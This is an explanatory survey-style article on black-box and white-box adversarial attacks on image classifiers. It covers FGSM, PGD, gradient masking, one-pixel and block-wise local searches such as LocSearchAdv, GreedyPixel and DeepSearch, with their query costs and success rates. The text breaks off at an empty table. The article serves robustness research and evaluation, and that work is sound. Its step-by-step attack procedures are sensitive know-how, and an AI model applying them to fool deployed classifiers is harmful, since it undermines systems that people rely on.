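# Local search and large neighbourhood search for adversarial inputs to neural networks

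## Adversarial inputs and local search: the basic ideas

Local search for adversarial inputs is a family of methods for making a neural network give a wrong answer by changing its input a little at a time. The network is usually a classifier, which takes an image, computes a score for each class (such as "cat" or "truck"), and outputs the class with the highest score. Such networks do well on ordinary photographs but can misclassify slightly altered copies of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a large image classifier, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to the eye. An image altered to cause a misclassification is called an adversarial input, and a procedure that searches for one is called an attack. Researchers mostly attack their own models, or each other's,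 to find out how robust they are.

Many attacks use calculus to decide which way to change the image. A local search tries a change, checks the network's output, and keeps the change if it helped.

### The margin

Write s(z, j) for the score that the network gives class j on input z, and y for the true class. The margin is

m(z) = s(z, y) − the largest s(z, j) over all classes j other than y.

If "cat" scores 4.1 on a picture of a cat and the runner-up, "dog", scores 3.6, the margin is 0.5. If the margin is negative, another class scores higher than the true one and the network misclassifies the picture.

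The attacker must also keep the change to the input small. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of which changes are allowed. Given a correctly classified input x, a distance measure and a limit ε (epsilon), the perturbation set contains every valid image whose distance from x is at most ε. An adversarial input is any member of this set with a negative margin m. An attack minimises m over the set and can stop as soon as m falls below zero.

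Only the sign of the margin determines whether an attack has succeeded. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger without changing any answer, so a margin of 0.5 on one network and 5 on another don't show which network is safer. Some attacks minimise the probability of the true class instead of the margin. This mostly works, but it is a less direct target because, with ten classes, a true class with probability 0.2 can still have the highest score.

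One input in the perturbation set with a negative margin proves that the network is breakable at x, but a failed search does not prove that x is safe. That requires a proof that the margin m is at least zero everywhere in the set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that even small networks have inputs for which nobody can find either an attack or a proof of safety.

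### What counts as a small change

Carlini and Wagner describe the three distances that most work uses. L∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L0 is the number of changed pixels, where a colour pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values differs.

These three distances can differ a good deal. Suppose a greyscale image has 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Raising all 784 values by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 2.8 and a pixel count of 784. Turning one black pixel of the original image white gives 1 for all three distances. A limit of 0.1 on the largest change allows the first altered image but not the second, and a limit of five changed pixels does the reverse. Neither limit matches what people notice very well, and Carlini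 and Wagner decline to say which distance is best.

The choice also changes the kind of search problem. A limit on the largest change gives a box, in which each value can move up or down by ε independently of the rest. A limit of k changed pixels gives a much more fragmented set, because the attacker has to choose which pixels to change before choosing their values. The average of two allowed images that differ from the original in different pixels may have 2k changed pixels, which is outside the set. Each permitted change can also be huge. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change few pixels, gives these properties as the reason the standard calculus-based tools have no direct counterpart for such attacks. Local search also seems most natural in this setting.

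### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and so can compute derivatives. People make this strong assumption to test a model against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs; each such evaluation is called a query.

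There are two kinds of black-box access. With score-based access, the network returns its scores or probabilities, so the attacker can see a margin shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 and tell that the last change helped. With label-only access, which NIST calls "decision-based", the network returns only a label, such as "cat". Every input before the first success looks equally good, so a search that relies on gradual improvement has nothing to guide it. Label-only attacks get round this by starting from an image that the network already gets wrong and moving along the boundary between right and wrong answers, towards the original image.

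### Following the gradient

The gradient of a function lists how fast the output changes as each input value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why it is so effective for attacks. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size w. If an attacker changes every value by ε, each in the direction that hurts the classifier, the score moves by ε·w·n. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. With invented but plausible figures of ε = 0.03, w = 0.05 and n = 3,072 (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), the score moves by about 4.6.

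Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where L is a loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step with ε = 0.25 gave a simple linear-type classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a small neural network one of 89.4%.

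Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, step t is

x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ],

with step size α. P is the projection: it moves any value that has strayed outside the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed one. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the set, runs PGD until the loss levels off, and then restarts from another random point in case the first run ended somewhere poor.

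To test whether PGD stops at poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of a handful of test images. The runs finished at widely separated points with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about where PGD ends up, but weaker evidence about which inputs exist, and they concede that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss. Later results suggest that ordinary PGD was missing some adversarial inputs. Across 43 models, the best standard setting that Croce and Hein tried, with the usual cross-entropy loss, left an average of 54.84% of test images still correctly classified after the attack. Their own version, which adapts its step size and uses a rescaled margin as its loss, reduced this to 48.53%.

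### When the gradient is no help

A more basic failure is called gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. The model still has adversarial inputs, but its gradients no longer help to find them.

It can happen through rounding. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the true class, and if a network's scores are large enough, the computer rounds that probability to 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein found a published model in which almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to 0, so PGD had no gradient to follow and the model looked robust. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, gave a much more accurate, and lower, estimate of its robustness.

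Papernot and colleagues showed the same thing with an attack that used only a network's answers. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to networks trained by defensive distillation, a method that flattens a network's response near its training images. They then trained an undefended network to imitate a defended one's answers and ran FGSM on the imitation, and the defended network misclassified the resulting images.

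Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. They also list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients: a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, random sampling finds adversarial inputs that PGD misses, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one. A well-run white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one, since an attacker who knows the weights can ignore them.

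So there is a case for local search even where gradients are available, because it measures the loss and doesn't need a derivative. But an attacker who sees only probabilities, all rounded to 1, has no differences to measure.

### The parts of a local search

Local search is much older than neural networks, and people have long used it for scheduling and routing. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) brought it to image classifiers in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. They describe it as a loop that evaluates some points near the current solution, then uses those values to choose the next solution.

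To specify a local search, a designer has to define its state, moves, objective, acceptance rule and stopping rule. The state is the current solution, for instance a list of changed pixels with their new values. A move is one permitted change to the state, such as flipping a pixel, and the neighbourhood is the set of states that one move can reach. The objective is the number to minimise, here the margin. The acceptance rule determines whether a candidate replaces the current state; under greedy acceptance, it does so only if it improves the objective. The stopping rule ends the search when the margin becomes negative, the queries run out, or no neighbour has a lower margin.

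*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes local search as a way of proposing candidates plus a way of accepting them, and notes that gradient attacks on pixels fit the same description. A PGD-style attack proposes exactly one candidate, computed from the gradient, and accepts it regardless of its effect on the loss. This shared description makes the two families easier to compare. It also allows hybrids that use the gradient to propose a move and the measured loss to decide whether to accept it.

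### A trap with three pixels

A local minimum is a state that no single move improves, though a better state may exist elsewhere. Suppose an attacker may flip any of three pixels, so there are eight possible images.

| Flipped pixels | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| {1} | 0.3 |
| {2} | 0.6 |
| {3} | 0.6 |
| {1,2} | 0.4 |
| {1,3} | 0.4 |
| {2,3} | −0.1 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.2 |

Greedy search starts with no pixels flipped and can flip one pixel per move. Flipping pixel 1 lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.3, while flipping pixel 2 or 3 raises it, so the search flips pixel 1. From {1}, undoing that flip returns the margin to 0.5, and flipping another pixel raises it to 0.4. Neither move lowers the margin, so the search stops at 0.3, even though the table contains an adversarial input.

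Greedy search gets stuck here because pixels 2 and 3 harm the network only when flipped together. If each pixel shifted the margin by a fixed amount regardless of the others, greedy single flips could never get stuck. There is some evidence that real networks come close to this. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, at the states its searches visited, the effect of swapping one pixel for another correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the two separate effects. Traps like this one may therefore be uncommon for pixels. But a high correlation over many swaps does not rule out a few pairs that behave like 2 and 3, and on an image that is hard to attack, such a pair may be the only improvement available.

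### Getting out

The simplest remedy is to restart from a random state. If the search always takes the best available flip, it reaches {2,3} from six of the eight possible starts; only "none" and {1} lead to the trap. Restarts are easy to program, but each one discards all information from the previous run.

Tabu search, which Fred Glover formalised in 1989, moves to the best neighbour even when it is worse than the current solution, and keeps a list of recent moves that it may not undo. In the example, the search goes from {1} to {1,2} at 0.4, then to {1,2,3} at 0.2, then removes pixel 1 and reaches −0.1. The list stops the search from returning to the local minimum it has just left, although here it would have moved on anyway because 0.2 is lower than 0.3. Attack designers adapt the idea freely. To avoid repeating failed candidates, the 2026 attack bars pixels that it has already proposed,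 whether or not the move worked, and clears the list after each accepted move.

Simulated annealing accepts a worse move, one that raises the objective by Δ, with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts high and falls during the run. Going from {1} to {1,2} raises the objective by 0.1. The search accepts that move 37% of the time at T = 0.1 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.02. If the perturbation set allows at most two flipped pixels, {1,2,3} is excluded, and every route from {1} by single flips must first raise the objective to 0.6.

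Alternatively, the designer can enlarge the neighbourhood. If each move can flip one or two pixels, {2,3} is among the six candidates in the first round. Even a search already at {1} escapes, because flipping pixels 2 and 3 together gives 0.2, and flipping pixel 1 back then reaches {2,3}.

The number of candidates grows much faster with image size for pairs of flips than for single flips. An image with N pixels has N single flips and N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For three pixels, that is three of each. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 single flips and 523,776 pairs, and one of 224 by 224 has 50,176 single flips and about 1.26 billion pairs. With 10,000 queries, a search could test all the single flips of the smaller image nearly ten times over, but only about 2% of its pairs. These figures assume one alternative value per pixel. With eight extreme colours to choose from, there are 64 times as many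 pairs.

Attackers sample from such a neighbourhood or use the gradient to choose where to look, rather than checking every candidate. Zhang and colleagues apply large neighbourhood search to activation patterns, the on/off states of the network's neurons. This method lets many of these states change at once and uses an integer-programming solver to choose their values.

### Counting the broken inputs

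An attack runs on a whole test set, and there are two common ways to report the result:

attack success rate = inputs the attack breaks ÷ inputs the network classifies correctly without an attack

robust accuracy = inputs classified correctly that the attack fails to break ÷ all test inputs

The attack success rate leaves out images that the network already misclassifies, since they would count as successes without any attack. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan restrict their counts to what they call "good" images for this reason. Robust accuracy includes those images and counts them as errors. If A is the ordinary accuracy and S the attack success rate, robust accuracy is A × (1 − S).

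Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank models differently. Suppose one network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 630 of them, so the success rate is 70% and robust accuracy is 27%. Another network classifies 600 correctly and the attack breaks 360 of them. The success rate is lower, at 60%, but robust accuracy is also lower, at 24%, because the second network was a worse classifier to begin with. For a fixed model and test set, the two measures always rank attacks the same way, and lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

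Measured robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack used to test it. The true figure, against a perfect attacker, can only be the same or lower. The size of the gap depends on how thoroughly the attack searched, so a fair comparison also needs query counts and a significance test. When Croce and Hein re-attacked more than 50 published models with an ensemble of four attacks, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% from the published value for 13 of them.

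## Changing one pixel at a time

The smallest change an attacker can make to an image is to alter one pixel. In December 2016, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan built the first explicit local-search attack from such changes. They began with a cruder method, altering a pixel picked at random to see how often that was enough to make the network misclassify the image.

### Critical pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. They work on normalised images, whose colour values can be positive or negative. To test a pixel, they keep the sign of each of its colour values and set the magnitude to a constant p. With p = 10, a pixel with values 0.8, −0.3 and 1.1 becomes 10, −10 and 10.

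They ran this test on 1,000 images from each dataset. For each image they drew random pixels, half as many as the image contains, changed each one separately and counted the critical ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, almost 80% of the pixels they tried at p = 100 were critical. The share was lower on MNIST digits, probably because most of their pixels are background. It was also lower on STL-10, where a single pixel matters less because the photographs are 96 by 96. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they changed random sets of 50 pixels instead, about 0.1% of each image. The test also works with label-only access to the network.

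The 80% figure depends on impossible pixel values. Normalised values usually lie within a few units of zero, so a value of 100 is far outside the range of any real image. In a weighted sum with weights of average size w, changing a pixel's three values by 100 can shift the score by about 300w, whereas changing all 3,072 values by 0.03, as in the earlier example of a gradient step, shifts it by 92w. It is therefore not very surprising that one enormous value can make a network misclassify an image. Smaller changes also worked sometimes. With p = 1, changing one pixel made a network label an automobile as a truck.

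The attack succeeds much less often when the changed pixel must have a valid colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates, to search for a single pixel to change. Each candidate holds a position and three colour values. In every round, the method mixes candidates to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it does better. Within 100 rounds, the attack succeeded on between 22.60% and 35.20% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, and on 16.04% of ImageNet images against AlexNet, an older network. A full run takes about 40,000 queries. Trying all eight extreme colours at every position of a CIFAR-10 image would take only 8,192 queries, but would miss any success that needs an in-between colour.

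### LocSearchAdv, round by round

To stay within the valid range, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan change several pixels moderately and choose them with care. Their attack, LocSearchAdv, holds one current image and tries to lower the probability that the network gives the true class. A run goes as follows:

1. Pick 10% of the pixel locations at random. This gives 102 locations on a CIFAR-10 image and about 5,000 on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224.
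2. For each location, copy the current image, apply the strong test change p to that pixel alone, and query the network.
3. Select the five pixels whose test changes lowered the true-class probability most.
4. Throw the copies away. In the current image, multiply the colour values of the five selected pixels by 1.5, and wrap any value that leaves the valid range round to the other end.
5. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image.
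6. Otherwise, draw a square around each of the five pixels, reaching five pixels in every direction. The locations inside the squares become the candidates for the next round, apart from any that the attack changed in the last 30 rounds.

The attack gives up after 150 rounds.

Step 3 needs care when reimplementing the method because the printed pseudocode, read literally, selects the least useful pixels. It sorts the copies by descending true-class probability and takes the first five, but according to the accompanying text, the useful pixels are those that decrease this probability the most.

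The wrapping in step 4 can turn a nearly white pixel nearly black. Suppose the valid range runs from −2 to 2 and the attack multiplies values by 1.5. A value of 1.0 becomes 1.5, a modest change. A value of 1.6 becomes 2.4, which is above the range, so the attack subtracts the range's width of 4 and gets −1.6. A value of zero stays at zero, so a mid-grey pixel may be useless to the attack even if it did well in the test.

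So the attack ranks pixels by one change and then applies a different one, and it changes five pixels at once after ranking them individually. These mismatches don't matter much if pixel effects roughly add up and grow in proportion to the change, but the new image isn't guaranteed to be better than the old one. The attack moves to it anyway, just as PGD accepts every step. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call their method greedy, but it is greedy only in how it chooses pixels, not in how it accepts moves.

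The attack adjusts the test change, p, as it runs. If the true-class probability stays close to 1 even in the five best copies, the attack increases p to get a clearer signal, because small changes barely affect the output when the network is that confident. If the average probability falls below about 0.3, it decreases p.

Limiting the search to the squares in step 6 implicitly assumes that harmful pixels lie near one another. After the first round, the search can't jump to a distant part of the image, because it can move at most five pixels a round in each direction. The 30-round bar works like a tabu list and pushes the search outwards. It excludes up to 150 pixels at a time, which is 15% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.3% of an ImageNet one.

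### What a round costs

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that each round after the first takes at most 500 queries, based on five squares of 10 by 10 pixels. Their formula for the squares includes both edges, which makes them 11 by 11 and raises the limit to 605. The true number is usually lower because the squares overlap. One more query checks whether the new image succeeds.

On one CIFAR-10 network, successful runs changed an average of 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38. At five pixels a round, that takes roughly eight rounds and, by the printed limit, about 3,600 queries. A run that uses every allowed round could take about 75,000 queries.

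In the 2017 version of *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan remark that the number of changed pixels also gives a bound on the average number of queries. But the pixel count must first be multiplied by 100 or more, since the attack may use 500 queries to choose five pixels. Readers who mistake the pixel count for the query count will think the attack needs far fewer queries than it does.

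The 2017 version also describes the search as a way to approximate the gradient, because testing pixels one by one shows which ones influence the output. In the 2016 version's ImageNet results, a little over 23% of the pixels the attack chose were in the top tenth by true gradient size, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. That overlap is far too large to be chance, but more than three-quarters of the chosen pixels were still outside the top tenth. Either the search estimates the gradient poorly or the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change to one pixel, and probably both are true to some extent.

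### Results against a single gradient step

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared their attack, LocSearchAdv, with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, on 18 combinations of network and dataset. LocSearchAdv produced the higher error rate on 15 of them. The table shows a selection, including all three where FGSM did better. Network-in-Network and VGG are image classifier designs, and batch normalisation is a common training aid that rescales the values inside a network.

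| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Error without attack | LocSearchAdv | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | yes | 11.65% | 97.63% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | yes | 11.62% | 97.51% | 11.62% |
| STL-10, Network-in-Network | yes | 29.81% | 58.17% | 54.85% |
| STL-10, Network-in-Network | no | 35.47% | 52.65% | 87.16% |
| STL-10, VGG | no | 43.91% | 59.38% | 91.36% |
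| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | no | 58.27% | 93.59% | 85.51% |
| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | no | 46.40% | 72.07% | 85.05% |

All three losses are on larger images. With 150 rounds of five pixels, LocSearchAdv can change at most 750 pixels, which is 73% of a CIFAR-10 image, 8% of an STL-10 image and 1.5% of an ImageNet image. The limit barely restricts the attack on small images, though it rarely needed that many pixels there.

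These error rates include images that the network got wrong before any attack. The attack success rate is the new error minus the original error, divided by the share of images that were originally right. For the first row of the table this is (97.63 − 11.65) ÷ (100 − 11.65), or 97.3%, so the correction changes little. For STL-10 with batch normalisation it is (58.17 − 29.81) ÷ (100 − 29.81), or 40.4%, so the attack fails on most of the images that were originally right, even though the error rate is 58%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later study of the attack by Su and colleagues, avoids the problem by counting only images that the network classified correctly.

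The two attacks also search different perturbation sets. FGSM moved every value in the image by 0.2 on the smaller datasets. LocSearchAdv changed 3.75% of the pixels in the first row, with an average change of 0.04 over the whole image, or roughly 1 for each value in a changed pixel. A network could be robust to one kind of change but not the other, so a higher error rate alone doesn't show that an attack's search is better.

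FGSM is a weak baseline because it takes only one gradient step, and Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *BreakingBED* that repeated steps are stronger. In their tests on CIFAR-10, LocSearchAdv did not reduce any network to chance accuracy, even after 200 rounds with a large change per pixel. PGD reduced the standard 20-layer network to chance within five steps. The limits on the two attacks differed here too, but the result makes it hard to take the 2016 comparison as evidence that LocSearchAdv outperforms gradient attacks in general.

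### When FGSM broke nothing

More strangely, FGSM left the error rate in the second row of the table unchanged at 11.62%. The same happened on the other three VGG networks with batch normalisation, where the error stayed at 26.50% on STL-10, 4.77% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 0.44% on MNIST.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that batch normalisation makes networks somewhat more resilient, but this seems unlikely to be the full explanation. LocSearchAdv raised the error on the same CIFAR-10 network to 97.51%, so adversarial inputs were plentiful. Even for a fairly robust network, some test images lie so close to a decision boundary that changing every value by 0.2 should push a few of them across it.

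Gradient masking would explain the exact match. If rounding has turned the whole gradient into zeros, FGSM changes nothing and the error rate stays the same. A mistake in the test code could have the same effect. Vemparala and colleagues describe a milder form of gradient masking in distilled networks, which are trained on the softened outputs of another network. The distilled network's gradients saturate, which makes FGSM weaker. Whatever the cause, the local search exposed the failure.

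### GreedyPixel

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also changes one pixel at a time, but it applies the same change that it tests and keeps it only if it helps. Its main setting lets each colour value change by at most ε = 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255, and does not limit the number of pixels changed.

The attack first ranks the pixels using a surrogate, a different network whose weights the attacker has. It computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the original image. Each pixel's priority is the sum of the absolute gradients of its three colour values. This ranking requires no queries to the target.

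The attack then visits the pixels in order of priority. Each of the three colour values can go to +ε or −ε, which gives eight combinations. The attack queries all eight, picks the one with the lowest margin on the target network, and keeps it only if that margin is below the current one. If it reaches the end of the list, it starts again from the top. It stops when the margin becomes negative or the queries run out.

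GreedyPixel tries only the extreme changes, +ε and −ε. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with 1,000 adversarial inputs from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, in which 70.43% of the changes were at one of these extremes. GreedyPixel could not reproduce the remaining changes, almost 30% of the total. But it needs only 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries for one pass over a CIFAR-10 image, while there are 2 to the power 3,072 ways to set all 3,072 values to an extreme.

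On an undefended CIFAR-10 network GreedyPixel broke every image, with an average of 1,997 queries. ImageNet was harder. With a budget of 20,000 queries, it broke 60.0% of images on ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 37.8% on a vision transformer. The arithmetic explains much of this. A full pass over an ImageNet image takes 401,408 queries, so 20,000 queries reach only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels. Success on ResNet-50 rose steadily as the budget grew:

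| Query budget per image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 89.2% |
| 100,000 | 98.1% |
| 200,000 | 99.6% |
| 400,000 | 99.9% |

At the largest budget, the attack averaged only 23,003 queries per image, because it succeeded early on most images and used the rest of its queries on a few difficult ones.

The surrogate's ordering adds only a little to the attack's success. With a random order and 20,000 queries, success on ResNet-50 was 54.9%, about five points lower than with the best surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on every image with a random order, and needed only 223 more queries on average. Most of the success therefore comes from testing all the extremes and accepting only improvements. An order from the target's own gradient raised success on ResNet-50 to 86.1%, but it requires the white-box access that the attack is meant to do without.

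*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes that the attack computes its pixel order from the original image and never revises it. Wang and colleagues tried a variant that recomputes the order every 100 pixels and restarts from the top. The changes became harder to see, but success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 40.0%, presumably because the search kept returning to the same pixels.

GreedyPixel also claims that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin any further, but this holds only after a full pass in which the attack accepts no changes. The attack judges each pixel against the current image, so a change it rejected early in the pass may become useful once later pixels have changed. Even when the claim holds, the result is only a local minimum, like the trap with three pixels. GreedyPixel doesn't depend on the gradient being right, but it can still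 get stuck where two pixels must change together.

In practice this seems to lower its success rate only slightly on CIFAR-10. Both GreedyPixel and AutoAttack broke every image on the undefended network, so a more informative comparison uses networks with adversarial training, which learn from attacked images in order to resist them. On three of these, black-box GreedyPixel had success rates of 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3%, against 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for white-box AutoAttack. GreedyPixel used only scores and still came within half a point of a strong gradient ensemble, which is a much better result than LocSearchAdv's wins over FGSM.

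The figures without a limit on ε need more caution. In that setting, GreedyPixel fooled the same three networks on 84.6%, 82.7% and 93.2% of images, compared with 72.5%, 75.5% and 57.1% for BruSLe, another black-box attack. But BruSLe could change only ten pixels, while GreedyPixel had no fixed limit on how many pixels it changed or by how much, so it could eventually replace the whole picture. Thirty volunteers judged the changes invisible in only 4 of 50 CIFAR-10 images from this setting, compared with 47 of 50 under the limit of 4/255.

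### Growing and shrinking a perturbation

A local search can also change one colour value at a time instead of a whole pixel, as Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) do in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values. Their two-phase method is called the stochastic growth attack with binary search refinement.

In the growth phase, the attack picks a colour value at random and raises it by a fixed step, so it can only brighten colours. It keeps the change unless the objective gets worse. The objective rewards a low probability for the true class and subtracts a penalty, with weight α, for the total size of the perturbation. The attack repeats this process until the network misclassifies the image.

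The second phase shrinks the perturbation by taking each changed value in turn and using binary search to find the smallest increase that still leaves the image misclassified. Binary search halves the interval at each test, so it finds this increase only if the image, once misclassified, stays misclassified as the value rises further. The order also matters, because shrinking the first values uses up most of the margin by which the image is misclassified, and later values may have no room left to shrink.

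Zarzecki and Arabas ran the method on each image with up to 1,000 random seeds. The runs ended with different perturbations and different objective values, so they concluded that the problem has many local optima and calls for global optimisation. That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The growth phase stops at the first misclassification, so different random paths would cross the boundary at different points even on a linear classifier, where one flat boundary separates the two classes.

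They then tested seven global optimisers, including a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution. Each kept a population of 500 perturbations of the whole image and ran for up to 500 rounds, or 250,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and α = 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97.40% of images and the weakest optimiser, INFO, on 53.25%. Zarzecki and Arabas compare INFO to greedy local search because it either succeeds quickly or fails. The success rates move in steps of 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet, which suggests that they tested about 77 and 20 images respectively, so small differences between optimisers mean little.

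With α = 0, nearly every success came at the first step, from the initial random perturbations, and hundreds of further rounds added almost nothing. Adding the penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 57.14% to 97.40%. So global search did find adversarial inputs that random noise had missed, at least when the objective included the penalty.

The results tables in Zarzecki and Arabas's study cover only the seven global optimisers and give no success rate or query count for the growth attack, so the study doesn't directly compare local and global search. GreedyPixel allows a rough comparison. It broke every CIFAR-10 image within a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, using some 2,000 queries on average. The best of the global optimisers broke 81.82% at a limit of 0.1, which is six times looser. The two studies attacked different networks, and Zarzecki and Arabas left every optimiser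 at its default settings, so better tuning might close some of the gap. For now, these results give an attacker little reason to spend the computation that a global search needs.

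## Changing groups of pixels at once

GreedyPixel needs 401,408 queries for one pass over an ImageNet image because it tests every pixel separately. This is especially wasteful under a limit on the largest change, where every value in the image may move by up to ε, so each contributes little. In the earlier weighted-sum example, with ε = 0.03 and weights of average size 0.05, moving one value shifts the score by 0.0015. Reducing a margin of 0.5 to zero takes more than 300 such changes, all in the right direction.

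An attacker can change many values with a single query by treating a block of neighbouring pixels as one unit. This assumes that neighbouring values should move in the same direction. Raising all 16 values in a 4 by 4 block of one colour channel shifts the score by 0.024 if the 16 weights share a sign, and by much less if they partly cancel. Blocks also leave fewer combinations to search. On a CIFAR-10 image where every value changes by +ε or −ε, 4 by 4 blocks reduce the number of possible settings from 2 to the power 3,072 to 2 to the power 192. That is still far too many to try, but one pass takes 192 queries instead of 3,072.

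### Choosing a set of blocks

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) turns this idea into a local search over sets. It allows only the two extreme changes, +ε and −ε, because a linear function on a box always has a maximum at a corner. Networks aren't linear, but when PGD was run to convergence on CIFAR-10 in the paper's experiments, most of the final changes were also at an extreme. The state is the set S of blocks at +ε, with all other blocks at −ε. Each move adds one block to S or removes one, and the attack tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.

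A run goes as follows:

1. Start with S empty, so that every value in the image is ε lower than in the original.
2. Take a batch of 64 blocks. Query the effect of adding each one to S, and record the gain in loss.
3. Take the block with the largest recorded gain and measure it again on the current image. Add it if the new gain is positive and still at least as large as every other recorded gain. If another block now has a larger recorded gain, return this one to the list with its new value. Stop adding when the largest gain is no longer positive.
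4. Go through the blocks in S the same way, and remove those whose removal raises the loss.
5. After the last batch, split each block into four, with half the side length. The small blocks keep the sign of the large one. Repeat from step 2.

The attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

Step 3 saves most of the queries. Remeasuring every remaining block after each addition could take 2,080 queries for a batch of 64. Instead, the attack measures all 64 once and then usually rechecks only the few at the top of the list. This shortcut, called lazy evaluation, is safe only if gains never increase as S grows.

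Blocks start at 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they start at 32 by 32, on a 256 by 256 perturbation that the attack stretches to fit the image. Both attacks therefore start with 192 blocks. Moon and colleagues report that most runs end long before the blocks get very small.

In 2019 the block attack had the best published results for score-based attacks under this kind of limit. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255 and at most 20,000 queries, it succeeded on 48.0% of images, with an average of 1,261 queries and a median of 356. Bandits, the strongest earlier attack, which estimates the gradient from queries, succeeded on 38.6% with an average of 1,877. On Inception v3, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the block attack succeeded on 98.5% of ImageNet images with an average of 722 queries, and Bandits on 94.9% with an average of 1,030.

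These averages cover only successful runs, so an attack looks slower if it also breaks difficult images near the end of its budget. Moon and colleagues therefore compared the attacks again on the ImageNet images that a weaker attack had also broken. On those images, the averages were 376 and 603 queries, a wider relative gap than before.

The attack was less effective under a tighter limit. At ε = 0.01, it found adversarial inputs for 81.3% of the ImageNet images, while white-box PGD found them for 99.5%. The block search therefore failed within its budget on almost a fifth of the images for which adversarial inputs existed.

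### DeepSearch and the effect of block size

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) uses similar blocks but treats the network as if it were linear. It tests each block in a batch starting from the same image, records the better direction for each, and then sets them all at once. It does not check whether a block's change still helps after its neighbours have changed. Once it has an adversarial input, it uses binary search to look for a smaller ε that still works.

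The linear assumption did not visibly harm DeepSearch's results. In the DeepSearch paper's tests on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepSearch succeeded on 47.7% of images with an average of 963 queries, compared with 47.4% and 1,228 queries for the attack by Moon and colleagues. On ImageNet, DeepSearch succeeded on 99.3% of images with an average of 561 queries, compared with 98.3% and 660 queries for Moon and colleagues' attack.

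They also varied the size of the starting blocks, which directly tests the value of grouping pixels. The table gives the average number of queries in successful runs. The defended networks used adversarial training.

| Starting block | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | SVHN, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
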